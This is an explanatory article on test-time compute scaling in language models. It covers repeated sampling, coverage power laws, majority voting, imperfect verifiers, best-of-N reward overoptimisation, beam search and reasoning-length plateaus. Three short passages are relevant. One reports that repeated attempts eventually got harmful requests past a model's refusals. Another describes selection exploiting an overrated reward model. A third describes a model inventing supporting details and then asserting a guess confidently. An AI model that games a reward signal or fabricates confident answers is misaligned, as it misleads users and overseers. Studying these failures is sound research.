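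On SWE-bench Lite, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. Five attempts by DeepSeek solved more issues than a single attempt by GPT-4o and cost less than a third as much. The largest relative gains came from very weak models, such as the tiny Pythia-160M, which went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH.

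For 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite issues, the tests were unreliable and could pass a solution on one run and fail the same solution on the next. More attempts therefore give wrong solutions more chances to pass. Brown and colleagues found similar results after removing those issues.

SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset for cheaper evaluation, is still available, but the SWE-bench site now shows SWE-bench Verified by default, a subset of 500 human-filtered tasks. Claude Opus 5 scored 97% on Verified, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a leaderboard that has since been archived. The two subsets contain different tasks, and part of the progress comes from better software around the models. Scores rose significantly when the research organisation Epoch AI upgraded its scaffolding, environments and token limits in February 2026, according to the change log in its own *SWE-bench Verified*.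 Even so, another 249 attempts could add at most three percentage points to a score of 97%.

### Why average coverage rises so slowly

Brown and colleagues found that coverage often rose in a nearly straight line when plotted against the number of attempts on a logarithmic axis. For many models and tasks, the negative logarithm of coverage fell roughly as a power of the number of attempts. When coverage is high, this negative logarithm is almost equal to the share of problems still unsolved. The power law fit noticeably worse on formal proofs.

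A power law is surprising here because the chance that all k attempts at a problem fail, (1 − p)^k, falls exponentially with k. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) checked 128 MATH problems and found that the failure rate on each did fall exponentially. The power law appears only in the average across problems, and it comes from differences in their pass rates.

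Let D(p) be the density of pass rates across a benchmark. After k attempts, the average failure rate is

$$F(k) = \int_0^1 (1-p)^k\, D(p)\, dp$$

For large k, only problems with very small pass rates still contribute. Suppose that near zero the density behaves like Cp^(b−1), where C and b are positive constants. Replacing (1 − p)^k with e^(−pk) and substituting z = pk gives

$$F(k) \approx C \int_0^\infty \left(\frac{z}{k}\right)^{b-1} e^{-z}\, \frac{dz}{k} = C\,k^{-b} \int_0^\infty z^{b-1} e^{-z}\, dz = C\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b}$$

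The last integral is the gamma function, which doesn't depend on k, so the average failure rate falls as k^(−b). Schaeffer and colleagues also prove, under mild assumptions, that if the average follows a power law, the density near zero must have this form.

After k attempts, the unsolved problems are mostly those with pass rates below about 1/k. If b is 0.3, the share of problems with pass rates below a given threshold halves each time the threshold falls by a factor of ten, because 10^(−0.3) is almost exactly one half. Making ten times as many attempts therefore halves the number of unsolved problems.

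The table compares an invented benchmark of this kind, whose pass rates p have density 0.3p^(−0.7) from 0 to 1, to one where every problem has the same pass rate. Both have an average pass rate of 23%.

| Attempts per problem | Unsolved, mixed pass rates | Unsolved, identical pass rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 10 | 44.1% | 7.3% |
| 100 | 22.5% | practically 0 |
| 1,000 | 11.3% | practically 0 |
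| 10,000 | 5.7% | practically 0 |

Putting a benchmark's average pass rate into the formula for a single problem can badly overstate coverage. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, point out that each halving of the failures requires 2^(1/b) times as many attempts. That factor is about 10 when b is 0.3 and 32 when b is 0.2.

For the Pythia models on MATH, Schaeffer and colleagues fitted exponents from 0.194 for the smallest model to 0.370 for the largest. Ten times as many attempts therefore reduce the negative logarithm of coverage by 36% for the smallest model and 57% for the largest. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) also found steeper slopes for models with more training compute on HumanEval, Chen and colleagues' set of 164 programming problems. The fitted exponents suggest that stronger models gain more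 from each multiplication of the number of attempts, whereas Brown and colleagues had the impression that curves within a model family differed only by a sideways shift.

Schaeffer and colleagues also found an exception that supports this explanation. They repeatedly tried to get models to answer harmful requests that the models should refuse. For most models the average followed a power law, but for Llama 3 8B it fell faster. Every request worked on that model within the budget, so there was no tail of extremely resistant requests to slow the fall.

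The link between pass rates and coverage can also reduce the compute needed for forecasts. In tests on synthetic data, Schaeffer and colleagues estimated the exponent from the distribution of pass rates, using 100 to 10,000 times less inference compute than fitting the coverage curve directly. But the forecast depends most on problems the model has hardly ever solved, and a small sample gives little information about those.

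### Where coverage stops

Under a pure power law, coverage would rise to 100%. If the model can never solve some share of the problems, coverage stops short of 100% by that share. As Brown and colleagues note, a model that gives every sequence of tokens some probability will eventually write every answer. But a pass rate of one in a trillion is effectively zero for any realistic budget. In their experiments, no Pythia model solved a single competitive programming problem in 10,000 attempts per problem.

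Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) tested for such a ceiling with 32 runs of GPT-5 on 290 very hard maths problems. Coverage rose from 29% to 46%, with successive doublings of the number of runs adding 5.4, 4.5, 3.3, 2.1 and 1.5 points. With the same first and last results, a straight line on a logarithmic axis would have added about 3.4 points per doubling, and a power law for the share of problems left unsolved would have added 3.8 points at first and 3.0 at the end. The actual gains shrank much faster, so the curve seemed to be bending towards a plateau, which Epoch AI guessed would be below 50%.

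As a check, Epoch AI picked ten of the unsolved problems and ran GPT-5 on each another 100 times, without success. No success in 132 attempts at a problem only makes a pass rate above about 2% unlikely. Epoch AI gives the example of a problem with ten steps, each of which the model gets right half the time. The pass rate is then about one in a thousand, and the model needs about 710 attempts for an even chance of solving the problem. The results also predate a June 2026 correction of the benchmark, so some correct answers may have been marked wrong because of errors in the answer key.

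The level of the plateau depends on the model. In Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on the same tiers, about the most Epoch AI had expected from GPT-5 with any number of runs. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 problems on the hardest tier in one run, including four that no earlier model had solved. All earlier models together had solved 13. Later models have scored much higher on these tiers.

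Some pass rates are very low because the model keeps making the same mistake. Bay and Yearick analysed 256 attempts by Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct at each of 500 MATH problems. Coverage reached 88%, compared with 27% for a single attempt, but the 256 answers to a typical problem were only as varied as 13 equally common ones. The attempts were still statistically independent, since a problem's pass rate hardly changed between five separate runs. If a model expands 2(3x − 7) wrongly 99% of the time, its pass rate is at most 1%, and the formula for coverage still holds.

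The formula fails when attempts share an opening. Suppose half of a model's openings lead to a correct answer 40% of the time and the other half never do. Ten attempts that each start fresh have an 89% chance of producing at least one correct answer. Ten continuations of a single opening have only a 50% chance, because half the time that opening never leads to a correct answer.

Lucky guesses, by contrast, inflate coverage. Someone who guesses blindly on a question with four options has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts. Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of reasoning that had led Llama-3-8B-Instruct to correct answers on GSM8K, and over 90% were valid. Of the 15 from the problems that were hardest for the model, 11 were valid, one was not, and three came from a problem with a wrong answer key. So luck explains little of that model's coverage on GSM8K, but it may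 explain more of Pythia-160M's 57% on MATH. FrontierMath makes lucky guesses less likely by asking for large integers or complicated expressions. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a stricter benchmark of 68 open problems that a system has to prove or disprove in the formal language Lean, so a correct guess without a proof earns no credit.

### Temperature and varied prompts

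Temperature, written T, controls how random the sampling is. Before each token, the sampler raises the model's probabilities to the power 1/T and rescales them to add up to one. Suppose a solution depends on one choice where the model gives the right option 10% and a wrong one 90%. At a temperature of 0.8, the right option has a probability of 6%, and you need about 11 attempts for an even chance of sampling it at least once. At 0.2, its probability is 0.0017%, and you need about 41,000 attempts. If the right option has the 90% instead, the low temperature is better, because nearly every attempt succeeds.

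This is why the best temperature depends on the number of attempts. For one version of Codex, Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 was best for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred. A comparison that uses the same temperature for every number of attempts can therefore understate what repeated sampling achieves.

Brown and colleagues relied only on temperature to vary their samples, and suggested that higher-level variation might help more. Different prompts, for example, can lead a model to different methods instead of different wordings of the same one. Suppose one prompt has a pass rate of zero on some problem and another has 10%, but nobody knows which is which. Using one prompt at random for all 20 attempts solves the problem 44% of the time, while splitting the attempts evenly between the two solves it 65%.

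*Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) introduces PlanSearch, which searches over plans written in ordinary language before producing code. The paper illustrates the value of variety with two invented sets of pass rates on three problems. The first set is 0.001, 0.7 and 0.9, and the second is 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25. With one attempt, the average chance of success is 53% for the first set and 13% for the second. The second set overtakes the first at 11 attempts, though the paper puts the crossing at roughly 20. After 100 attempts, the average chance that at least one is right is almost 100% for the second set and 70% for the first.

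## Choosing the answer: why imperfect checking limits search

High coverage helps the user only if the system returns one of the correct attempts. Some tasks have an exact checker, such as Lean for formal proofs or the rules of chess for checkmate. Such a checker may still reject some correct attempts, for example because it runs out of time, but more attempts can make up for that.

Most tasks have no exact checker, so the system can instead choose an answer by counting how often attempts agree, running tests that catch only some errors, or having a model judge the answers. Any of these methods can pick a wrong answer when a right one is available, and drawing more samples sometimes makes this mistake more likely.

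### Voting returns the most common answer

Majority voting needs no checker. As attempts accumulate, each answer's share of the votes approaches the model's probability of giving it, so the vote settles on the model's most common answer. Suppose a model answers 14 in 45% of attempts and 7 in 40%. The vote returns 14 about 70% of the time with 100 attempts and about 96% of the time with 1,000. This happens whether or not 14 is correct, so if the correct answer is 7, more attempts make the vote more likely to be wrong.

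*Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* shows the limits of majority voting with Gemini 1.5 Pro on AIME, an American mathematics competition. Choosing the most common answer from 50 attempts was as accurate as choosing it from 10,000. On one problem, 124 of 200 attempts gave the answer 1 and just one gave the correct answer, 601, so more attempts would only have made the wrong answer more certain to win.

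Accuracy can also rise at first and then fall. Lingjiao Chen and colleagues observed this in *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) and traced it to benchmarks that mix easy and hard questions. In an invented example, each question has two possible answers, and the model is right 85% of the time on 60% of the questions and 45% of the time on the other 40%.

| Votes per question | Accuracy, easier questions | Accuracy, harder questions | Overall accuracy |
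|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 45% | 69% |
| 7 | 99% | 39% | 75% |
| 101 | 100% | 16% | 66% |
| 1,001 | 100% | 0.1% | 60% |

A few votes are enough to remove most errors on the easier questions. On the harder ones, the wrong answer is only slightly more common than the right one, so it takes many votes before the wrong answer wins nearly every time. The system does best here with seven votes, and with 101 it does worse than with a single attempt.

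### False positives put a ceiling on accuracy

A checker that accepts or rejects each attempt can rescue a rare correct answer, which voting can't. But if it accepts some wrong answers too, accuracy has a limit that more sampling doesn't raise. Let p be the pass rate and f the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts, and suppose it accepts every correct one. The probability that an accepted answer is correct is

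$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}$$

If 1% of attempts are correct, and the checker accepts every correct answer and 2% of wrong ones, the chance that an accepted answer is correct is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.0198), or about 34%. This chance doesn't depend on the number of attempts. The table shows the results if the system returns the first answer that the checker accepts.

| Attempts allowed | At least one attempt would be correct | Correct answer returned | Wrong answer returned | Nothing accepted |
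|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 2% | 97% |
| 10 | 10% | 9% | 17% | 74% |
| 100 | 63% | 32% | 63% | 5% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 34% | 66% | practically 0% |

Accuracy rises with coverage for the first ten attempts, then falls far behind it. For 90% of accepted answers to be correct, the checker would have to accept only about 0.11% of wrong answers instead of 2%. A checker that accepts 2% is good enough for a model with a pass rate of 50%, since 98% of the accepted answers would be correct.

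A second checker that makes independent mistakes would also help. If each accepts 2% of wrong answers, only 0.04% get past both, and an answer that passes is correct 96% of the time. Another option is to vote among the accepted answers. With one checker, a thousand attempts would yield about ten correct accepted answers and twenty wrong ones. The correct answer wins the vote if the wrong ones are all different, but loses if most of them come from one mistake that the checker can't detect.

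### Weak models and incomplete tests

Programmers usually check code with unit tests, which run it on selected inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how often code that passes such tests is wrong. They sampled solutions to two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, and kept those that passed the original tests. They then ran these solutions on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more tests. For a task that asks for a function returning the positive numbers in a list, a model wrote code that also converted each number to an integer. The code passed the original tests, which contained only integers, but failed when the list included fractions.

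Weaker models produced a higher share of these false positives, and the reliability of a model's accepted solutions rose almost linearly with its single-attempt accuracy. Some weaker models could not match GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy with any number of samples, because the share of their accepted solutions that were correct was below that accuracy.

Part of this gap arises simply because a weak model submits more wrong programs to the incomplete tests, as the formula implies. The difference between models was larger on tasks with poor tests. Stroebl and his co-authors had to exclude tasks where the two sets of tests contradicted each other, but they report that this hardly changed the results. The tests came with the benchmarks, so the experiments don't show how well a model's own tests would work.

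False positives also become more common with each further attempt, even though every attempt at the same task has the same chance of success. Most easy tasks have a solution accepted within an attempt or two, so the tasks that remain are mostly hard ones, where a false positive is more likely. In a simple model that Stroebl and colleagues fitted to Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of tasks are easy, with a pass rate of 87%, and the rest are hard, with a pass rate of 13%. The tests accept every correct solution and a quarter of wrong ones. The following figures, calculated from these values, show how quickly false positives become more common.

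| Attempt, if the tests rejected all earlier ones | Correct and accepted | Wrong but accepted | Share of accepted solutions that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 56% | 11% | 84% |
| 2nd | 26% | 19% | 58% |
| 3rd | 15% | 21% | 42% |
| 4th | 13% | 22% | 38% |

Now suppose that a correct solution earns one point, a wrong one loses one point, and returning nothing scores zero. The system should make a second attempt, because it is more likely to add a correct solution than a wrong one, but not a third, even if we ignore the computation it uses. If a wrong solution loses two points, the system should stop after one attempt, and if a wrong solution loses ten, the system shouldn't try at all.

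Stroebl and colleagues found a similar pattern in their actual samples. When the penalty for a wrong solution was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in that comparison. The best number depended heavily on the model and the penalty. False positives grew much more slowly for Code Llama and Cohere's Command models, so many more attempts were worthwhile when the penalty was low. The researchers do not explain this difference.

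### Best-of-N and overoptimisation

Best-of-N with a learned reward model favours overrated answers, just as a chess search favours overrated moves. Stronger selection can therefore make the results worse, as Cobbe and colleagues saw beyond 400 samples. Researchers call this reward overoptimisation.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this problem systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting human judgements for every experiment would have been expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy models on its labels, used a proxy to select answers, and graded those answers with the large model. As selection grew stronger, the score from the proxy kept rising, while the score from the large model rose and then fell.

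To compare methods, they measured how far selection moves the output away from the base model. Their measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of how much more likely an answer is after selection than before. For best-of-N, it has a simple formula. Let u be the fraction of the base model's answers that score lower than a given answer. For a single random answer, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of N, its density is Nu^(N−1), because the other N − 1 answers must all score lower. If no two answers tie, the divergence is therefore

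$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \log\!\left(N u^{N-1}\right) du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

Each tenfold increase in N adds about 2.3 once N is large, so selection pushes the output away from the base model only slowly.

The change in the large model's score from its starting value followed a curve of the form d(α − βd), where d is the square root of this divergence and the constants α and β depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = α/(2β). The table uses invented constants, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

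| N | Divergence | d | Gain in true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.87 | 0.81 |

Most of the gain comes from the first ten samples, and the gain peaks at about 150. With 10,000 samples, the result is slightly worse than with ten. It would still take about 24 million samples to lose the whole gain, so best-of-N with a moderate N is fairly safe even with this flawed reward model.

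Later theory explains why a reward model that is accurate on average can still fail. Best-of-N can make any answer at most N times as likely as under the base model, since the answer must appear among the N samples. If the reward model's mean squared error on the base model's answers is ε², its mean squared error on selected answers can therefore be as high as Nε², and the typical error can reach ε√N. On a scale from 0 to 1, an error of 0.05 could become 0.5 with 100 samples. This is the worst case, in which the selected answers are exactly the ones the reward model overrates.

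In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), Huang and colleagues analysed this trade-off between finding good answers and magnifying errors, and showed that best-of-N can do well with a suitable N but that its worst-case performance declines when N is too large. Their remedy limits how much more likely an answer can become than it was under the base model, so a rare answer is less likely to be chosen just because it scores highly. The method's guarantee doesn't deteriorate as the number of samples grows, but it still can't make up for the reward model's failure to recognise a good answer.

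### A larger pool can make checking easier

The best evidence against a general decline comes from *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, a paper by Google researchers. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 200 solutions per problem and then checked each one up to 50 times. For each check, it rewrote the solution as a theorem with supporting lemmas and looked for errors. When the top solutions had close scores but different answers, the model compared each pair 100 times and chose the solution that won the most comparisons.

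| Problems solved | One attempt | Voting over 200 | Self-verification over 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (15) | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| MATH (500) | 426 | 460 | 467 |
| LiveBench Math (200) | 104 | 118 | 135 |
| LiveBench Reasoning (140) | 63 | 75 | 97 |

These results come from single runs, and AIME has only 15 problems, but the gain on LiveBench Reasoning is large enough to take seriously. The pairwise comparisons also mattered, since without them self-verification solved 457 MATH problems, three fewer than voting. Comparing solutions shows where they differ, and models find an error much more easily when told where to look.

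Among problems where at least one solution was correct, self-verification also chose a correct solution more often as the number of solutions grew, even though there were more wrong ones to reject. The researchers argue that a larger pool is more likely to contain a correct solution with a clear, complete argument, which is easier to recognise. On the AIME problem where only one attempt in 200 found 601, that attempt scored 98%, while no attempt that answered 1 scored above 36%.

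These findings are compatible with overoptimisation, because the effect of a larger pool depends on which answers can get the highest scores. Suppose 10% of attempts are correct, and one in 20 of those is clear enough to outscore ordinary wrong attempts. Suppose also that one in 1,000 wrong attempts is convincing enough to outscore everything else, and that the system chooses wrongly if the pool contains neither kind. The system is then right 36% of the time with 100 attempts, 60% with 400, 40% with 1,000 and 1% with 5,000. An experiment that stopped at 200 attempts would show steady improvement.

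The improvement up to 200 solutions shows that performance need not decline early when the checker is good, though it could still decline later. The checker here was the same model that wrote the solutions. Researchers call the improvement a model gets from filtering its own outputs the generation-verification gap.

### Scoring unfinished answers

A system can drop bad solutions before they are complete. In beam search, the model extends several partial solutions by one step each, a verifier scores the results, and only the few with the highest scores continue. This saves a lot of computation when the scores are accurate, but if the verifier rejects every partial solution that could have succeeded, the search can't recover.

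Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared beam search with repeated sampling. They used two models, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, and two kinds of verifier, a process reward model and a value function for partial solutions. At each step, beam search kept one in eight partial solutions.

With a single finished solution, search guided by the process reward model beat repeated sampling by more than 20 percentage points on the GSM8K word problems. With 16 solutions, repeated sampling was ahead, and with 32 it led by about 5 points. On the harder MATH problems, repeated sampling overtook value-guided search at four solutions. At 32, it led value-guided search by about 20 points and search guided by the process reward model by nearly 30. Guided search generally fell further behind on harder problems, where people most want it to help.

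Yu and colleagues then examined the failures of value-guided search. In 77% to 89% of them, the model had at every step produced a partial solution that could still lead to the correct answer, but the verifier had discarded all of these at some point. Giving the verifier more candidates for the first step often didn't help. More problems then had a usable candidate, but the verifier became little better at keeping one, and sometimes worse.

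The comparison favours search by matching the methods on the number of finished solutions, even though beam search generates several times as many candidates at each step. But it also measures coverage, which doesn't require choosing an answer and gives independent attempts an advantage over solutions that share an opening. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) found a similar crossover when they compared beam search with best-of-N in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, so the use of coverage doesn't fully explain the crossover.

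How the system combines step scores also affects what it discards. *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling* lists four common methods: the lowest score, the product, the sum and the average. The product, which Lightman and colleagues used, penalises long solutions even if every step looks sound, and the average doesn't. Unlike beam search, Monte Carlo tree search can return to a branch that scored badly early on, but it still depends on the scores, and returning takes time.

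Beam search can also work without a verifier for partial solutions. In *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning*, He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) analyse a version that keeps the partial answers the model itself rates most likely and uses a reward model to score only the finished ones. The main advantage over best-of-N is that errors don't multiply over the whole answer. In Epoch AI's example of a ten-step problem, a complete attempt succeeds only about one time in a thousand, but a search that keeps the right continuation at every step needs far fewer samples.

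The ordinary version of this search can still lose the right answer through bad luck, because it estimates the model's probabilities from N samples at each step. Most tokens are rare, but there are so many that some will turn up by chance and look more likely than they are. For a right token with a probability of 2%, He and colleagues construct a case where the search has at least a 50% chance of losing the right answer if it takes 156 or fewer samples per step. In general, the number of samples has to grow with the square of 1/probability. If the algorithm ignores tokens below a minimum estimated frequency, the number needed grows almost in proportion to 1/probability instead.

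This result relies on the strong assumption that, at every stage, the right answer is more likely than every alternative by a clear margin. Under that assumption, a model that chose its most likely token each time would already write the right answer. The theory therefore explains how to avoid sampling errors, but not how to succeed when the model prefers a wrong approach. He and colleagues show that without the assumption, a search that keeps one partial answer can lose the right one at least three quarters of the time, no matter how many samples it uses.

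### Open-ended answers

An explanation or a piece of legal advice has no final number to vote on. In *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, Ahmed and Elafifi (2026) instead grouped up to 64 answers by meaning and returned the most central answer in the largest group. On mathematics, where they grouped answers by final result, accuracy rose by 10 to 29 percentage points across three models with two to three billion parameters. On open-ended prompts, a model judge's scores rose by at most 0.30 points on a ten-point scale.

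The models' open-ended answers were too similar for voting to help much. On a typical prompt, nearly all 64 answers from the main model fell into one group. A larger model from the same family had the same problem, but the base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions, gave varied answers. Raising the temperature didn't solve the problem, because the loss in quality outweighed the benefit of added variety by 0.64 points.

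Answers with the same meaning can still differ in quality, and voting does not select the best one. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) tested a language model as the judge on open-ended tasks and found that best-of-N improved consistently as N grew. Using the judge to guide revisions also helped. Beam search was less dependable, and with Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, it did worse than answering directly. The judge is probably less reliable when it has to predict the quality of a finished answer from a fragment. In the beam-search tests, the judge also had a scoring rubric, which a user with a new question may not have.

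In professional work, the usefulness of such selection depends on how closely the judge agrees with experts. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report from Thomson Reuters, compares scoring methods with the ratings of four legal experts on legal questions from several US jurisdictions. When a model gave each answer a single overall score, the correlation with the experts' ratings was 0.35. A method that checked the answer's claims and its coverage of required points separately reached 0.78. However, this method takes its criteria from a reference answer written in advance. It can help compare models or provide a training signal on questions that have a reference answer, but it can't choose among answers to questions that don't yet have one.

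## Longer reasoning and longer agent runs

In the methods above, a program outside the model decides which attempts to drop. A reasoning model can do much of this within a single text, as when it checks its 7 in the fraction problem and goes back to the expansion. The model acts as both policy and verifier, and it also determines when to stop. The failed branch stays in the text, and the model reads it again as it writes every later token. This can keep the model from repeating the mistake, but it can also pull later reasoning towards it.

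Developers teach models to reason this way mainly through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards attempts whose final answers pass an automatic check. There are three common ways to control how long a model reasons, and *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) used all of them. OpenAI's models have an effort setting, such as low, medium or high. Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 accept a token budget. With open models, a researcher can use budget forcing, which edits the text as the model writes it. Muennighoff and colleagues introduced this method in 2025 with their model s1. If the model is about to stop reasoning too early, the program adds the word "Wait", and the model continues, often by rechecking its work. When the budget runs out, the program inserts the marker that ends the reasoning,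 and the model has to answer.

In 2024, OpenAI published the first well-known curve for this kind of search, the roughly straight line for o1 on a logarithmic axis. Later experiments have extended such curves far enough to show that they bend.

### Where the gains flatten

In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) used budget forcing on two open models with 32 billion parameters, R1-32B (a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1) and s1-32B. They gave each model 60 AIME competition problems at budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens. With 500 tokens, R1-32B solved 28.2% and s1-32B solved 24.8%.

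| Budget range (tokens) | R1-32B, gain per 500 tokens (points) | R1-32B, accuracy at end of range | s1-32B, gain per 500 tokens (points) | s1-32B, accuracy at end of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 to 2,000 | +3.2 | 37.8% | +2.8 | 33.2% |
| 2,000 to 4,000 | +1.8 | 46.5% | +1.5 | 41.8% |
| 4,000 to 6,000 | +0.9 | 50.2% | +0.7 | 44.5% |
| 6,000 to 8,000 | +0.9 | 53.8% | +0.6 | 47.1% |
| 8,000 to 12,000 | +0.1 | 55.8% | −0.2 | 47.6% |
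| 12,000 to 16,000 | −0.3 | 54.9% | −0.6 | 45.8% |

The gain per doubling is a better test than the gain per 500 tokens, which shrinks from the start but would also shrink if accuracy rose in a straight line on a logarithmic scale, as o1's does. R1-32B gained an average of 6.4 points per doubling up to 8,000 tokens, but only 1.1 points from 8,000 to 16,000. The curve therefore bends at around 8,000 tokens. Accuracy peaks near 12,000.

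The evidence for a plateau is much stronger than the evidence for a decline, and the exact figures are less reliable than the overall shape of the curve. Each model gave one deterministic answer per problem, so accuracy could be 55.0% or 56.7%, but not 55.8%. The table also lists a loss per step for s1-32B between 8,000 and 12,000 tokens, even though its accuracy rises over that range. R1-32B's decline after its peak is about half a problem. On 198 graduate-level science questions, the same model peaked at 10,000 tokens and then lost 2.5 points, or about five questions.

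Newer and larger models also reach a plateau. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026), a study from Meta, tested models on 820 new problems that require several kinds of reasoning at once. It scored each model at each effort setting on a common ability scale, on which the tested models span about three units. Six models gained between 0.6 and 0.9 units between the low and high settings, about the difference between two separate frontier models. GPT 5.4 Pro gained only 0.012 units from the high setting to the highest, well within the margin of error. Scores still had room to rise, since even the strongest configuration got full marks on only about 39% of the problems.

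*GIM* also found an apparent decline that came from failed attempts. The standard GPT 5.4 had a lower raw score at its highest setting than at the one below, but 2.3% of the attempts at the highest setting had failed, mostly for technical reasons. Counting those attempts as missing instead of wrong put the highest setting back ahead. Long runs have more chances to time out or get cut off, so any reported drop at the highest setting needs this check.

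How much reasoning is useful depends on the task. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) compared nine models on eight kinds of task. When scheduling meetings, models wrote more as the constraints tightened and kept much of their accuracy. When looking for the shortest route through a set of points, their responses stopped getting longer after about the sixth of eight difficulty levels, while their accuracy continued to fall. Token counts are also a poor guide to which model is more accurate. On the 2025 AIME problems, DeepSeek R1 used at least five times as many tokens as Claude 3.7 Sonnet for about the same accuracy.

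### Why more reasoning stops helping

Part of the flattening comes from easy problems that the model has already solved. Zhou and colleagues found that the best budget on MATH ranged from about 1,000 tokens for the easiest level to 7,500 for the hardest. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (Prucs, Csutora and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern across 19 open models, whose accuracy levelled off with much less compute on school arithmetic than on competition problems.

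Longer reasoning can also lead a model to give up a correct answer. Suppose each extra stretch of reasoning corrects a wrong answer with probability a and spoils a correct one with probability b. Accuracy then settles where corrections and losses balance, at

$$\frac{a}{a+b}$$

Suppose each extra stretch of reasoning corrects 10% of the model's wrong answers (a) and spoils 5% of its correct ones (b). Accuracy then approaches a limit of 67%. A model that starts at 30% gains 5.5 points from the first stretch, and each later gain is 15% smaller than the last. At the limit, the model still changes its answers, but it loses as many correct ones as it gains. If the remaining wrong answers are harder to fix and a drops to 2%, the limit drops to 29%, and more reasoning lowers the model's accuracy.

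In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, R1-32B reached the correct answer to a counting problem, 220, within 4,000 tokens. With 8,000, it changed the answer to 198 after reasoning that it might have counted some cases twice. The researchers read 80 cases where the model had lost a correct answer. In 54 it had explicitly reconsidered and rejected the answer, in 16 it had made a mistake while trying another method, and in 10 the text had become repetitive or unfocused. From 1,000 tokens onwards, they also report 142 changes from wrong to right answers and 31 from right to wrong, but these counts can't be right as described, because they imply a net gain of 111 solved problems in a set of only 60.

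More reasoning is least useful when the model doesn't know the relevant facts. Zhao and colleagues tested 14 models on factual questions without letting them look anything up. At its highest setting, o4-mini reasoned more than eight times as long as at its lowest, but its accuracy hardly changed. On questions that combine several facts, GPT-5's accuracy rose a few points from low to medium effort, but no further at high effort.

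Zhao and colleagues explain this with a limit from information theory. A model's reasoning depends only on the prompt, the weights and the random choices made in sampling. If none of these contains information about a person's birthday, no amount of reasoning can supply it. More reasoning may still help a model recall or combine facts it does have. In mathematics, by contrast, the problem statement usually determines the answer, so the model can in principle work it out.

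Extra reasoning can also make a model too willing to guess. Zhao and colleagues told most of the models to answer only when sure. When gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, went from low to high effort on one set of questions, 95% of its new wrong answers were to questions it had declined to answer at low effort. In one example from its reasoning, the model suggested a date tentatively, made up details to support it, and then stated it confidently.

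The researchers also measured where the final wrong answer first appears in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning. It appeared 46% of the way through at low effort and 17% of the way through at high effort. High-effort reasoning was more than eight times as long, so the wrong answer took more tokens to appear, but the model then wrote more than four fifths of its reasoning with that answer already in its context.

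### Tasks where longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Long answers are wrong more often than short ones, but length may not be the cause. Prucs and colleagues found that nearly all their models used more compute on wrong answers than on right ones. Much of this difference may arise because hard problems lead to both long reasoning and mistakes. Testing whether length causes errors requires varying the length of the reasoning on the same questions.

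In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning length in two ways. They either asked models to reason for a given amount or had a model answer each question five times and ranked the answers by length. The ranking controls for question difficulty, but an answer may still be long because the model had already made a mistake. Requesting a given amount of reasoning provides better evidence of causation, although the requests changed the actual length only modestly.

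The prompt in the simplest task mentions an apple and an orange, adds some irrelevant statements about probability, and asks how many fruits there are. With little or no reasoning, all the models were almost always right. Claude Opus 4's accuracy dropped to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning got longer, under both methods. With five distracting statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy dropped from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest, but requested budgets produced no such drop. OpenAI's o3 was much steadier, and it improved with higher requested budgets when the distractions were snippets of code.

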